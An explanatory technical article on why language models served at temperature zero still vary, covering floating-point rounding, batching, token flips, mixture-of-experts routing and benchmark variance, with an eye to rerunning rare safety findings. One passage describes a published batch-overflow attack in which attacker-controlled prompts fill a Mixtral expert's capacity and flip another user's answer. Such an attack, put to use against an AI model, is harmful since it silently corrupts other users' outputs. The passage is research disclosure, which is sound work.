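# Why served language models give different outputs at temperature zero, and what this means for rerunning rare-behavior findings

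## How a served model produces text, and what temperature zero fixes

A large language model generates text by scoring every possible next piece of text, adding one, and repeating the process. Most people use these models by sending a prompt to a company's server, which returns an answer. At temperature zero, the server picks the highest-scoring piece every time, so the same model and prompt should give the same answer. Hosted models often give different answers anyway, and so do open models run on researchers' own machines.

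This variation matters little to most users, but it matters more to safety researchers who have seen a model do something alarming once in thousands of runs and want to see it again or show a colleague. They would like an exact rerun, in which the same request gives the same tokens. Providers sometimes retire a model or change its weights without changing its name, but answers vary even when neither has happened.

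### One request, step by step

The researcher first chooses a model. Many providers offer snapshots, which are dated versions of a model. These providers say that a snapshot's weights (the numbers that training produced) do not change. The researcher then sends a request that names the snapshot and includes the prompt, a temperature and sometimes a seed.

Software on the server splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model then makes a forward pass, in which layers of matrix multiplications and other arithmetic turn the tokens into a list of numbers for the last position in the text. A final multiplication turns that list into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

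Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy customer-service agent with a vocabulary of four actions and logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. With *z* for a logit and *T* for the temperature, token *i* gets

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At a temperature of 1 the four actions get 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At 0.5 the leader's share rises to 87%.

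Above temperature zero, the server draws the next token at random with these probabilities. The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number called the seed. So even random sampling repeats exactly if the seed and the logits are the same.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software handles this case separately. It picks the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding, and in an exact tie it typically picks whichever token comes first in the vocabulary. The seed has no effect because nothing is drawn at random. Temperature zero fixes the rule for choosing a token from the logits, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic that produces them.

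The server appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases of this work, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model reads all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in the KV cache. These results are called "keys" and "values", and later tokens look them up. In decode, each step processes the newest token, adds its keys and values to the cache and produces one more token. A 1,000-token answer therefore needs about 1,000 passes, each of which depends on the tokens and cached results from earlier passes.

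Servers process many requests together in a batch, because handling one at a time would waste most of an expensive chip's capacity. When Gond and colleagues went from 10 simultaneous requests to 11 on their test system, total output rose from 845 to 931 tokens per second, so the eleventh request barely slowed the others. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave it as they finish, so the batch size can change from one token to the next. The text of the other requests doesn't affect the answer, but the number of them can, because it changes how the chip organizes its sums.

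### Why the order of addition matters

A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most of these models, carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel. Many kernels perform reductions, which combine many numbers into one, as when a matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products. Unlike in exact arithmetic, the order of the additions can change the total, because the chip rounds each result to the nearest number its format can hold.

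Floating-point addition is non-associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). For example, bfloat16, a common format for language models, keeps 8 significant bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only the even numbers. If 256 + 1 + 1 is added from the left, the first result, 257, has to be rounded. It is exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties picks the neighbor whose last of the 8 bits is zero, which is 256. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again. If the two ones are added first, the sum is 256 + 2, which is 258 and needs no rounding.

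Real kernels usually multiply numbers in bfloat16 but keep the running total in a 32-bit format with 24 significant bits, then round it to 16 bits at the end. In the 32-bit format, both orders give 258, but other sums can still differ slightly depending on the order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, which add up to slightly different 32-bit numbers in different orders.

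Whole matrix multiplications behave the same way. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026) ran seven of them in 32-bit arithmetic on three models of NVIDIA GPU, using the standard kernels. None gave identical bits on all three. When two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale.

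Rounding back to 16 bits removes many differences of that size. But when a total lies near the boundary between two bfloat16 values, a tiny difference can change which value it rounds to, and the results then differ by a full step. Over dozens of layers, some of these larger differences reach the logits.

None of this requires chance. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, includes a short program that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and finds the same bits every time. The order of addition changes when the shape of the input changes, since different shapes call for different ways of dividing up a sum, and the size of the batch is part of the shape. (A server whose result for each request stayed the same to the last bit, whatever else was in the batch, would have batch invariance. Most ordinary kernels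 lack it.)

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, therefore describe the variation as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than noise. In their tests on a small open model, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same statistics, as if all three followed one path. Rerunning a text by itself never changed a token. The variation still looks like noise to a user, who cannot tell which path a request took.

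### When a rounding difference changes a token

Most of these differences don't change the answer, because greedy decoding depends only on which logit is largest. A change is more likely to matter when the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits at a given position, is small. If a numerical change makes a different logit the largest, the server picks a different token, which is called a token flip.

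Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition. Let z(v) be the logit of token *v* in one run, and δ(v) the amount by which that logit differs in another run. Suppose that token *a* leads in the first run. Leaving exact ties aside, it loses the lead in the other run if and only if some rival *b* satisfies

δ(b) − δ(a) > z(a) − z(b).

The proof rearranges the condition for token *b* to overtake *a*, z(b) + δ(b) > z(a) + δ(a), into δ(b) − δ(a) > z(a) − z(b). If *a* is the leader and *b* is the runner-up, the right-hand side is the margin. So the runner-up overtakes the leader when its perturbation minus the leader's exceeds the margin. A perturbation that raises both logits equally does not change their order, however large it is.

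When a change in batch size flips a token, the replacement is usually the second most likely candidate. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) examined such flips in five open models. In four of them, the replacement was one of the top two candidates at least 94% of the time. In the fifth, a model trained to write out long reasoning, the figure was 70%.

Yuan and colleagues report a case in which the most likely token changed between two runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. The gap between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Neighboring bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step probably caused the flip.

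Margins that small are uncommon. Cooper and colleagues measured 2.6 million positions in three open models and found that the median margin ranged from 4 to 19 across the models. About 1% of positions were within 0.1 of a tie, and roughly one in 10,000 were within 0.001. For comparison, moving a bfloat16 model from one GPU type to another shifted the margin by a median of 0.063. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) ran a small open model in several ways that are mathematically equivalent but round differently, and collected 296 positions where two answers first differed. The margin was 0.375 or less at all of them, compared with a median of 3.12 over all positions.

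A finer number format makes flips rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared texts processed alone with the same texts in a batch of 32, over 32,640 positions. They counted 320 flips in bfloat16, 45 in float16 (another 16-bit format, which keeps 11 significant bits), and none in 32-bit arithmetic. Flips can still occur in 32-bit arithmetic, however. Cooper and colleagues found that, close to a tie, the share of positions within a given distance of it is proportional to that distance. Ten times the precision therefore gives a tenth as many flips, and only identical arithmetic eliminates them entirely.

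### From one flip to a different text

A small chance per token adds up over a long answer. If each token flips with probability *p*, given that everything before it agreed, then *L* tokens come out identical with probability (1 − p)^L. Take p = 0.0005, one flip in 2,000 tokens:

| Length of answer | Chance that two runs agree throughout |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 95% |
| 1,000 tokens | 61% |
| 5,000 tokens | 8% |

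That value of *p* is illustrative and on the low side. Chu and colleagues measured flip rates of 0.3% to 1.3% per token when they varied the batch size. At 0.3%, only about 5% of 1,000-token answers would be unchanged. The rate depends on the model, the number format and how much the arithmetic differs between the two runs. It is zero if the arithmetic happens to follow the same path in both.

The formula also assumes that every position is equally likely to flip, so it somewhat overestimates how many answers change. Khan and R tested a speed-up called speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens in one pass. On school math problems, it flipped 7 tokens per 1,000. At that rate, the formula predicts that 59% of 128-token answers would change. On other problems from the same collection, 41% did (30 of 73). Cooper and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the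 calculation for differences between GPUs, and their predictions were also too high, at a median of 1.5 times the measured rate. A likely reason is that some answers contain many near ties and others few. When *p* varies like that, more answers stay unchanged than the average *p* would suggest.

After a flip, the two runs differ in their input as well as their rounding, because the model reads the new token as part of the text at the next step. Nothing in the process corrects this difference. Chu and colleagues measured the effect in the KV cache of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Until the first flip, the stored values in the last layer stayed a small, steady distance from those of a reference run. At the flip, that distance jumped more than fortyfold.

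Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time, then again under changing batches, and compared the resulting 512-token answers. The two versions commonly agreed for hundreds of tokens. After they first differed, the next stretch of agreement was close to zero tokens long for most of the requests plotted. This is partly because the answers were compared position by position. One extra word shifts everything after it, so the same wording can count as a mismatch.

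Outputs that diverge can still reach the same final answer. Du and colleagues ran a small model on 100 math problems, once in bfloat16 and once in float16. Only 41 pairs of answers matched token for token, but 58 pairs reached the same final number. Of the 59 pairs that differed, 24 also differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens.

### What the researcher sets and what the operator sets

The settings in a request are only some of the factors that determine the answer. The others are in the serving stack, meaning the hardware, kernels, scheduler, caches and settings between the request and the model's weights.

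| | Set by | What it determines at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Researcher | The input tokens, apart from text that the operator adds |
| Snapshot | Researcher | The weights |
| Temperature | Researcher | The rule that leads from logits to a token |
| Seed, where the provider accepts one | Researcher | Nothing, since there is no random draw |
| Batch | Operator | The shape of each computation, and through it the order of addition |
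| Hardware | Operator | Which kernels can run, and how the chip rounds inside them |
| Kernels | Operator | The order of addition and the precision of running totals |
| Cache state | Operator | Whether the model reuses stored results, which keep the rounding of the pass that wrote them |

Yuan and colleagues say that users often can't control the hardware factors, and Chu and colleagues say the same about which requests share a batch. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine is both researcher and operator, so they can hold every factor in the table constant. Khan and R did this for 60 prompts, running one request at a time on one GPU, and got the same 60 answers on a second run.

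The prompt can also change between runs. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date before the user's text. When a set of runs went past midnight, the date in the prompt changed. This change, rather than any difference in arithmetic, caused up to 37.6% of the answers to differ between GPUs in a comparison that otherwise showed no differences.

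## 2021 to 2024: first reports, and the thread-order and mixture-of-experts explanations

### What users and alignment researchers saw

Reports of this variation go back at least to 2021, when a user of Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote code, described it in a thread on the company's developer forum titled *A question on determinism*. The user had sent the same prompts repeatedly, including one asking for balls that bounce on the screen, and got different code each time despite using identical settings and temperature zero. The user worked around this by saving any program worth keeping.

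People replied that the cause was small differences in GPU arithmetic, which could change the choice when two tokens were nearly tied. The user then suggested measuring the variation instead of trying to remove it, for example by looking at the spread over 50 runs of a prompt that ended in "Draw 10 circles".

Users reported the same thing with later models. In *Possible bug?*, another thread on the forum, a user who got different outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo at temperature zero asked whether OpenAI intended this. The user also pointed out that the problem spreads when one model's output becomes another's input.

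In early 2023, alignment researchers encountered varying outputs at temperature zero. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) were studying how language models represent tokens when they found some, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " guiActiveUn", that GPT-3 models seemed unable to repeat. They suspected that these strings had entered the vocabulary from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads but hardly appeared in the training text.

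Most of their tests used davinci-instruct-beta, an older GPT-3 model, because ChatGPT had no temperature setting and kept changing. At temperature zero, they asked the model to repeat the string "StreamerBot" and got "You're a jerk." When they regenerated the answer, they often got an evasive reply instead. For " guiActiveUn", the model answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often.

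*SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes testing 133 tokens in 12 wordings of the request, for a total of 1,596 prompts. Many prompts produced more than one answer. The researchers rarely regenerated an answer more than 15 times, and they expected there was a lot more to find.

They guessed that floating-point errors caused the variation and that the odd tokens made it visible. A model that has barely seen a token in training may give several continuations almost the same logit, so rounding alone could change the output from an insult to an evasion. They had heard from people with inside knowledge of GPT that such errors were known but rare. They reported no measurements of the gaps between these logits, so this part of the explanation remained a plausible guess.

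Readers who discussed the post proposed other causes. One had seen the probability of a likely token shift by about 1% between calls, on ordinary prompts as well, and blamed low-precision arithmetic. Another objected that low precision alone would round the same way every time, so something else had to differ between calls. Readers suggested different hardware, parallel sums that finish in a different order, and exact ties between 16-bit logits (though software typically breaks those consistently). One said that different batch sizes could change the order of addition even on the same hardware. This turned out to be the main cause, but the explanation didn't become widely known for another two and a half years.

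### The thread-order explanation

In the meantime, most people repeated a version of the 2021 replies. A GPU runs thousands of threads, or small streams of work, at once. To add up a long list of numbers, each thread can total its own share and then add the result to a shared running total. If the threads do this as they finish, the order of addition depends on timing, which changes from run to run. An operation called an atomic add stops threads from overwriting one another's contributions, but it doesn't put them in a fixed order.

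If a different thread holds each number in the earlier bfloat16 example of 256, 1 and 1, the total is 258 when the thread with 256 finishes last, and 256 otherwise.

In *Engineering with the mother of all prompts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2023) gave a typical short explanation of why outputs differ. Jones wrote that temperature zero should in theory guarantee the same behavior, but that shared processors change the timing of concurrent processes and 16-bit numbers have limited precision.

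Much of this explanation is right, including the roles of addition order and near-ties. Some GPU programs do use atomic adds and give different sums on different runs. The explanation also fits what Rumbelow and Watkins saw, since it predicts the most variation on prompts where the model has several almost equal options.

But it also predicts that one GPU will often give different results when it does exactly the same work twice. A participant in the 2021 thread had already found that repeated calculations on the same GPU gave the same results, which raised the question of whether OpenAI's servers mixed different GPUs or drivers. Thinking Machines Lab later pointed out, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, that a typical forward pass usually contains no atomic adds.

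One participant in the 2023 discussion suggested a way to tell the two possibilities apart. If the same input can give 10,000 different outputs, the cause is probably scheduling, because no provider has 10,000 kinds of hardware. This test would work better with logits than with text, because a near-tie between two tokens produces only two continuations at that point, however many slightly different sets of logits lie behind them. The even split between "robot" and "banana" could therefore come from two arithmetic paths or from thousands.

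### Chann's argument about GPT-4

At a round-table meeting with developers, someone asked OpenAI's staff why GPT-4's output varied, according to 机器之心's Chinese article *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?* (roughly, "What makes GPT-4's output so random?"). The staff replied that they were confused too, and that the cause might be a bug or some nondeterminism in optimized floating-point code.

Sherman Chann, a developer, proposed a different cause in a blog post of August 4, 2023. According to Best of AI's summary of the post, which has the same title, *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), Chann argued that the variation came from the model's design, not from a bug or inaccurate arithmetic. In a sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the others are not used for that token.

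The mixture-of-experts explanation came from a passage in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues that was mostly about classifying images. They wrote that sparse MoE models route tokens in groups when they limit how many tokens each expert may take. If a group contains tokens from several inputs, those tokens share the same limited places, so the model is deterministic for a whole batch but not for any single sequence in it.

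Chann combined this with the assumptions that GPT-4 was a sparse MoE model, as many people believed at the time, and that OpenAI processed requests from different users together. If both were true, and if each expert could process only a limited number of tokens, a user's prompt could reach different experts depending on what other users sent at the same time.

The evidence was a small experiment, whose script morganmcg1 (2024) adapted and posted online in *Non-determinism in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mixtral*. The adapted script sends the same request to each model 30 times, limits each response to 128 tokens, and counts the distinct responses. The prompt is for an "extremely randomized story" with unpredictable events, and another setting makes the models less likely to end the story early. Besides the chat models GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo, the script lists four older models: text-davinci-003, text-davinci-001,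 davinci-instruct-beta and davinci.

GPT-4 varied substantially more than the older models. GPT-3.5-turbo appeared to as well, and Chann speculated that it might also be a mixture-of-experts model.

The result is weak evidence for the mixture-of-experts explanation. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design, so nobody outside the company could confirm that the model had experts or that those experts had limits. The comparison also lacked a model of known design that differed from GPT-4 only in this respect. In January 2024 morganmcg1 added Mixtral, an open model known to be an MoE, but posted the code without any counts.

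The number of different texts also depends on things unrelated to experts. A request for a wildly unpredictable story probably creates many near-ties, and may create more in one model than in another. The effect on the count can be large. About 68% of 128-token answers would match a reference run at the lowest flip rate that Chu and colleagues measured, compared with about 19% at the highest.

A stronger objection is that models without experts also give varying outputs. GPT-3's published design has no experts, and davinci-instruct-beta, which gave Rumbelow and Watkins the differing robot and banana answers, belongs to the GPT-3 family. So experts can't be necessary for variation at temperature zero, although they might add to it.

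The two explanations can both be true, as the details of routing show, but forum users later treated them as rivals. A participant in *Why the API output is inconsistent* considered them the two strongest theories and thought both far more likely than that OpenAI wasn't really using greedy decoding.

### How a router chooses experts

Most layers of a language model contain a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces many of these networks, each with a router and a set of smaller networks called experts. Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, divides the router's work into a few steps.

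At each MoE layer, a token arrives as a list of numbers, *u*. The router holds a list of the same length, *e*(*i*), for every expert *i*. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a score for each expert:

s(i) = u · e(i).

A softmax turns these scores into shares. The router keeps the *k* experts with the largest shares and rescales those shares to add up to 1. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer's output is the average of their results, weighted by the rescaled shares.

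Mixture-of-experts models are attractive because they use only some of their parameters on each token, which reduces computation. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters are used on any one token (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024, *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*).

Each score depends only on the token, the text before it and the weights. In exact arithmetic, a router that simply gave every token its top *k* experts would therefore make the same choices whatever other requests were in the batch.

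### When an expert is full

Trouble starts when too many tokens go to the same expert. The others then sit idle while the busy one finishes, and its share of the work may not fit into the memory set aside for it. Many MoE designs therefore give each expert a capacity, meaning a maximum number of tokens per batch. Hayes and his coauthors give the usual formula:

capacity = round(C × k × tokens / n),

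where *k* is the number of experts per token, "tokens" is the number of tokens in the whole batch, *n* is the number of experts, and *C* is a slack factor. If C = 1, the places are just enough for a perfectly even distribution. A larger *C* leaves room for some imbalance.

In the routing method that Hayes and colleagues call "vanilla", the software goes through the batch in order and gives each token a place with its first-choice expert. If *k* is more than 1, it then goes through again for the second choices, and so on. Once an expert is full, later tokens routed to it overflow. Depending on the design, an overflowing token goes to another expert or gets no expert for that choice. In the second case, the token's numbers skip that expert and pass to the next layer through a bypass called the residual connection.

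For example, suppose a batch has 8 tokens, 4 experts (A to D), one expert per token and a slack factor of 1. Each expert then has a capacity of 1 × 1 × 8 / 4 = 2 places. The first four tokens in the batch come from another user's request, and the other four come from yours. The router's first choices for your tokens y1, y2, y3 and y4 are A, C, B and D.

Suppose that the first choices for the stranger's tokens s1 to s4 are B, C, D and A. Everyone gets a place. Now suppose that a different stranger is in the batch, and that the first choices for those four tokens are A, A, B and C:

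| Expert | Places taken with the first stranger | Places taken with the second stranger |
|---|---|---|
| A | s4, y1 | s1, s2 (no place left for y1) |
| B | s1, y3 | s3, y3 |
| C | s2, y2 | s4, y2 |
| D | s3, y4 | y4 (one place empty) |

Your prompt, the weights and the router's scores for your tokens are the same in both cases, but y1 no longer goes to its expert. In later layers, y2, y3 and y4 attend to y1's stored keys and values, so the change affects them too.

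This would happen even if arithmetic had no rounding error, so kernels that always add in the same order would not prevent it. The content of the other requests matters as well as their number, because the content determines which experts fill up. If the server ran exactly the same batch again in the same order, it would get exactly the same result, which is what Puigcerver and colleagues meant by a model that is deterministic only at the batch level.

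During decode, each request contributes only its newest token, so the eight tokens could come from eight different users. The competition repeats at every step of the answer, among whichever requests are in the batch at that step.

A request's position in the batch also matters. If each token goes to one expert, a request at the front can't lose an expert slot to a request behind it. If each token goes to two, it can, because the software assigns every token's first choice before any token's second. In another design, Expert Choice, each expert selects its highest-scoring tokens from the group. Puigcerver and colleagues note that several experts may pick the same token while some other token gets no expert, so the other tokens in the group can affect the result there too.

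Hayes and colleagues showed that this kind of overflow can change a real model's output. They gave Mixtral a batch of eight 12-token prompts. The last was a request for the sum of 1 and 1, and an imagined attacker controlled the other seven. The model's most likely next token was "2", at 25.9%, ahead of "1" at about 20%. A program then altered the attacker's tokens at random and kept the changes that narrowed this gap. On the 60th attempt, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places of one expert. This displaced a token from the arithmetic prompt, and "1" became the most likely answer.

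The researchers had to add the capacity limit themselves because Mixtral's standard code has none. The attack failed without the limit, when the limit was at least half of the batch's tokens, and when the arithmetic prompt came first in the batch. The experiment shows that other prompts in the batch can change an answer through overflow. It doesn't show how often ordinary prompts would do so, since a search program chose these ones to change the answer, or whether GPT-4 had such limits.

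### Near-ties between experts

Without capacity limits, neighbors in the batch can still affect routing, but only through rounding. The router's scores are sums of products, so their last digits can change with the batch. This usually doesn't change which experts are chosen, but if the experts ranked *k* and *k* + 1 have almost the same score, a rounding difference can swap them. Token flips happen the same way, but an expert swap occurs inside the model and can happen at any MoE layer and for any token, including those in the prompt.

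For example, suppose the router must choose two of four experts, whose scores are 2.100, 1.304, 1.301 and 0.400. It picks the first two and gives them weights of 69% and 31%. If rounding raises the third score by 0.004, the third expert replaces the second and gets its 31% weight. In a dense model, which has no experts, such a small change would normally cause a similarly small change in the layer's output.

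The swapped experts always have the smallest weight among those chosen, which limits the effect of a swap when *k* is large. But with one expert per token, a swap replaces the whole expert contribution. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model and warns that small numerical differences can send tokens near a decision boundary to a different expert.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often such swaps occur between two programs. They had an MoE model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answer 2,048 math problems in SGLang, a popular serving program. Then they ran the same texts through Megatron, a training program, and compared the routers' choices. About 10% of the choices differed, or roughly six layers per token, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

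These figures compare two programs, SGLang and Megatron, that use different kernels throughout. Two runs on one server that differed only in batch size would probably have fewer swaps. But the study does show how much swaps add to the difference in token probabilities once they happen. It measured that difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two programs give every token the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. The divergence was about 0.0015 for the MoE model and about 0.0006 for a dense model from the same family.

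Ma and colleagues then made Megatron use the experts that SGLang had chosen, without changing the rest of its arithmetic. The divergence fell to 0.00075, closing nearly 90% of the gap between the MoE model and the dense one. Tokens whose probabilities differed sharply between the two programs became ten times rarer. This is good evidence that expert swaps, rather than some other feature of MoE models, cause most of their extra sensitivity.

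Engineers who train MoE models by reinforcement learning now often use this trick, because training on the wrong experts can make a run collapse. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system for such training and explains that SGLang can return the chosen experts along with the text. The record holds one number per token, layer and chosen expert, so it takes about 1.5 megabytes for a 1,000-token text and a model with 48 layers and eight experts per token. A researcher who runs an open model could use the same records to find the first layer where two runs used different experts.

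Near-ties seem to become more common as designers split models into more and smaller experts. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small MoE models with 8 to 64 experts, keeping total size and computation per token the same. Xin counted a choice as a near-tie if the gap between the scores of the last expert chosen and the first one left out was less than 1% of the spread of the scores. Near-ties made up 2.7% of choices with 8 experts and 23% with 64.

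Xin's experiments were about training, where rounding differences also change the weights, so most of the results don't carry over to a served model with fixed weights. The earliest training steps are the most comparable, because the weights had hardly diverged by then. At step 8, a routing choice that differed between two runs had a smaller gap than one that didn't in 97% to 100% of comparisons. However, more near-ties didn't make the finished models' outputs diverge more, so it is risky to assume that a model with many small experts will vary more in its answers just because its routing varies more.

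In a model without capacity limits, then, the router amplifies rounding differences but doesn't create them. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an inference program that avoids rounding differences by using only whole numbers, so that in two open models, with 64 and 128 experts, the choice of experts depends only on the weights and the input. Floating-point arithmetic can also give reproducible outputs if the order of addition stays fixed. Thinking Machines Lab later got 1,000 identical answers this way from Qwen3-235B, a large MoE model, according to tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026).

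### What MoE servers do now

Whether Chann's mechanism matters today therefore depends on whether servers still enforce capacity limits, and sources disagree somewhat on this. Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many MoE models were trained and deployed with limited buffers and order-dependent routing, although the open model they tested had no limit by default. *DiFR* (2025), a paper about checking which model a provider really runs, still lists capacity limits as one reason a token's experts can depend on other requests.

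*Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025), on the other hand, describes existing MoE models as often "dropless" during inference, so every token goes to all the experts its router picked. This is slower when the load is uneven. In one open model, OLMoE, the busiest expert received more than seven times the average number of tokens. To reduce this delay, DeepSeek-V3 keeps extra copies of its busy experts on other GPUs. The copies have the same weights, so using them doesn't change which experts the router picks, though it can change how many tokens each copy processes together.

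A common compromise seems to be limiting capacity during training and lifting the limit afterwards. Xin did this, with a slack factor of 1.25 in training and no dropped tokens in evaluation. So for open models on ordinary serving software, near-ties are probably the main way neighbors affect routing. Companies that keep their models' designs secret may or may not limit capacity when serving them.

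Even when a server drops no tokens, the text of the other requests in the batch affects how many tokens reach each expert, and so the shape of that expert's matrix multiplications. Two batches of the same size but with different contents can therefore lead to different rounding in an MoE model. The difference comes only from the order of addition, so a kernel that keeps that order fixed for every shape removes it.

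Capacity limits could also return, because they save time. He et al. propose bringing them back at inference and report that OLMoE's expert layers ran 30% faster, with a 0.9% loss in performance. The loss depends heavily on how the server chooses which tokens to drop. In one comparison on eight benchmarks, with each expert limited to 1.5 times the average load, dropping the last tokens in the batch cut the average score from 64.0 to 55.1, while dropping those with the lowest router scores cut it only to 63.1.

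Another advantage of the second method is that shuffling the batch doesn't change which tokens lose their places. But a request's output still depends on other requests, because a token keeps its place only if its score is among the highest for that expert in the current batch, and the other scores come from other people's text. On a server that used this method, exact reruns would depend on who else was using the model, even if every sum came out the same to the last bit.

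## 2024 to 2026: how much outputs, scores and safety readings vary

The early explanations were based on little data. From 2024, researchers ran whole benchmarks repeatedly at temperature zero and counted how often the text, the answers and the scores changed.

### Five hosted models, ten runs each

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested hosted versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral-8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3 at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They gave each model eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions each, ranging from college math to picking the funniest edit of a band's name. Each model did every task ten times with a few solved examples in the prompt and ten times without.

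On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. No model had repeatable accuracy on every task. Variation increased with answer length, as one would expect if each token has a small chance of changing between runs.

The researchers could only guess at the cause because they couldn't inspect the servers. But when they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs, without the usual speed optimizations, it gave the same results every time. The variation therefore probably came from the serving stack, though this test doesn't show which part.

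The paper also reports a gap of "up to 70%" between the best and worst possible performance. Both scores combine all ten runs rather than coming from single runs. A question counts as correct in the best possible score if any run got it right, and in the worst only if every run did. The largest gap came from Mixtral on 100 college math questions, with a best possible score of 75% and a worst of 3%. So Mixtral got 3 questions right in all ten runs, 25 in none, and the other 72 in some runs but not others.

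No actual run came close to either figure. Mixtral's median score on this task was 31.5%, and for any given model and task, the scores of actual runs differed by at most about 15 points. Suppose a model takes a ten-question test twice, answering only the first five questions correctly in one run and only the last five in the other. Both runs score 50%, but picking the better answer to each question gives a best possible score of 100%, and picking the worse answer gives a worst possible score of 0%.

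The gap also widens with more runs. If a model has an independent 30% chance of getting each question right on each run, then over ten runs it will get about 97% of the questions right at least once and almost none right every time. The gap is then about 97 points, even though most single runs on a 100-question test would score within 5 points of 30%.

The gap is still useful as a count of the questions that a model answers inconsistently. However, the paper's discussion at one point cites Mixtral's 72 points as an example of the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring runs, which the paper defines as a separate measure. Llama-3-70B, a dense model, also had a wide gap on the same task, with a best possible score of 85% and a worst possible score of 22%.

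### Reasoning models on different hardware

In 2025, Yuan and colleagues ran open models on their own machines and deliberately varied the serving conditions. They tested 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran each configuration in three number formats.

Two of the four models tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The table gives results for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems. Each figure is a standard deviation across the 12 configurations, all of which used greedy decoding.

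| Model | Accuracy, bfloat16 | Accuracy, float16 | Accuracy, 32-bit | Answer length, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 tokens |

Part of the difference in length comes from the experiment's token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

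The paper's abstract describes these results as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length, and Cooper and colleagues repeat the figures in that form. But a standard deviation is smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest values. For 12 scores on a 30-problem test to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the highest and lowest must differ by at least six problems, or 20 points.

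The figure is surprisingly large. If each of the 30 answers had an independent 50% chance of being right, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, and a model that reliably solves some problems should vary less. With twelve configurations, the estimate may be too high by chance, or some configurations may have done worse on many problems at once. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points.

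Much of the change in the text did not show up in the MATH500 scores. In bfloat16, over 90% of that model's answers differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

Yuan and colleagues also tried random sampling, averaging accuracy over many answers to each problem. Across six configurations in bfloat16, the standard deviation of the first model's average accuracy on AIME was 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.4 points with 64. They recommend sampling several times and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic if a researcher can do only one greedy run.

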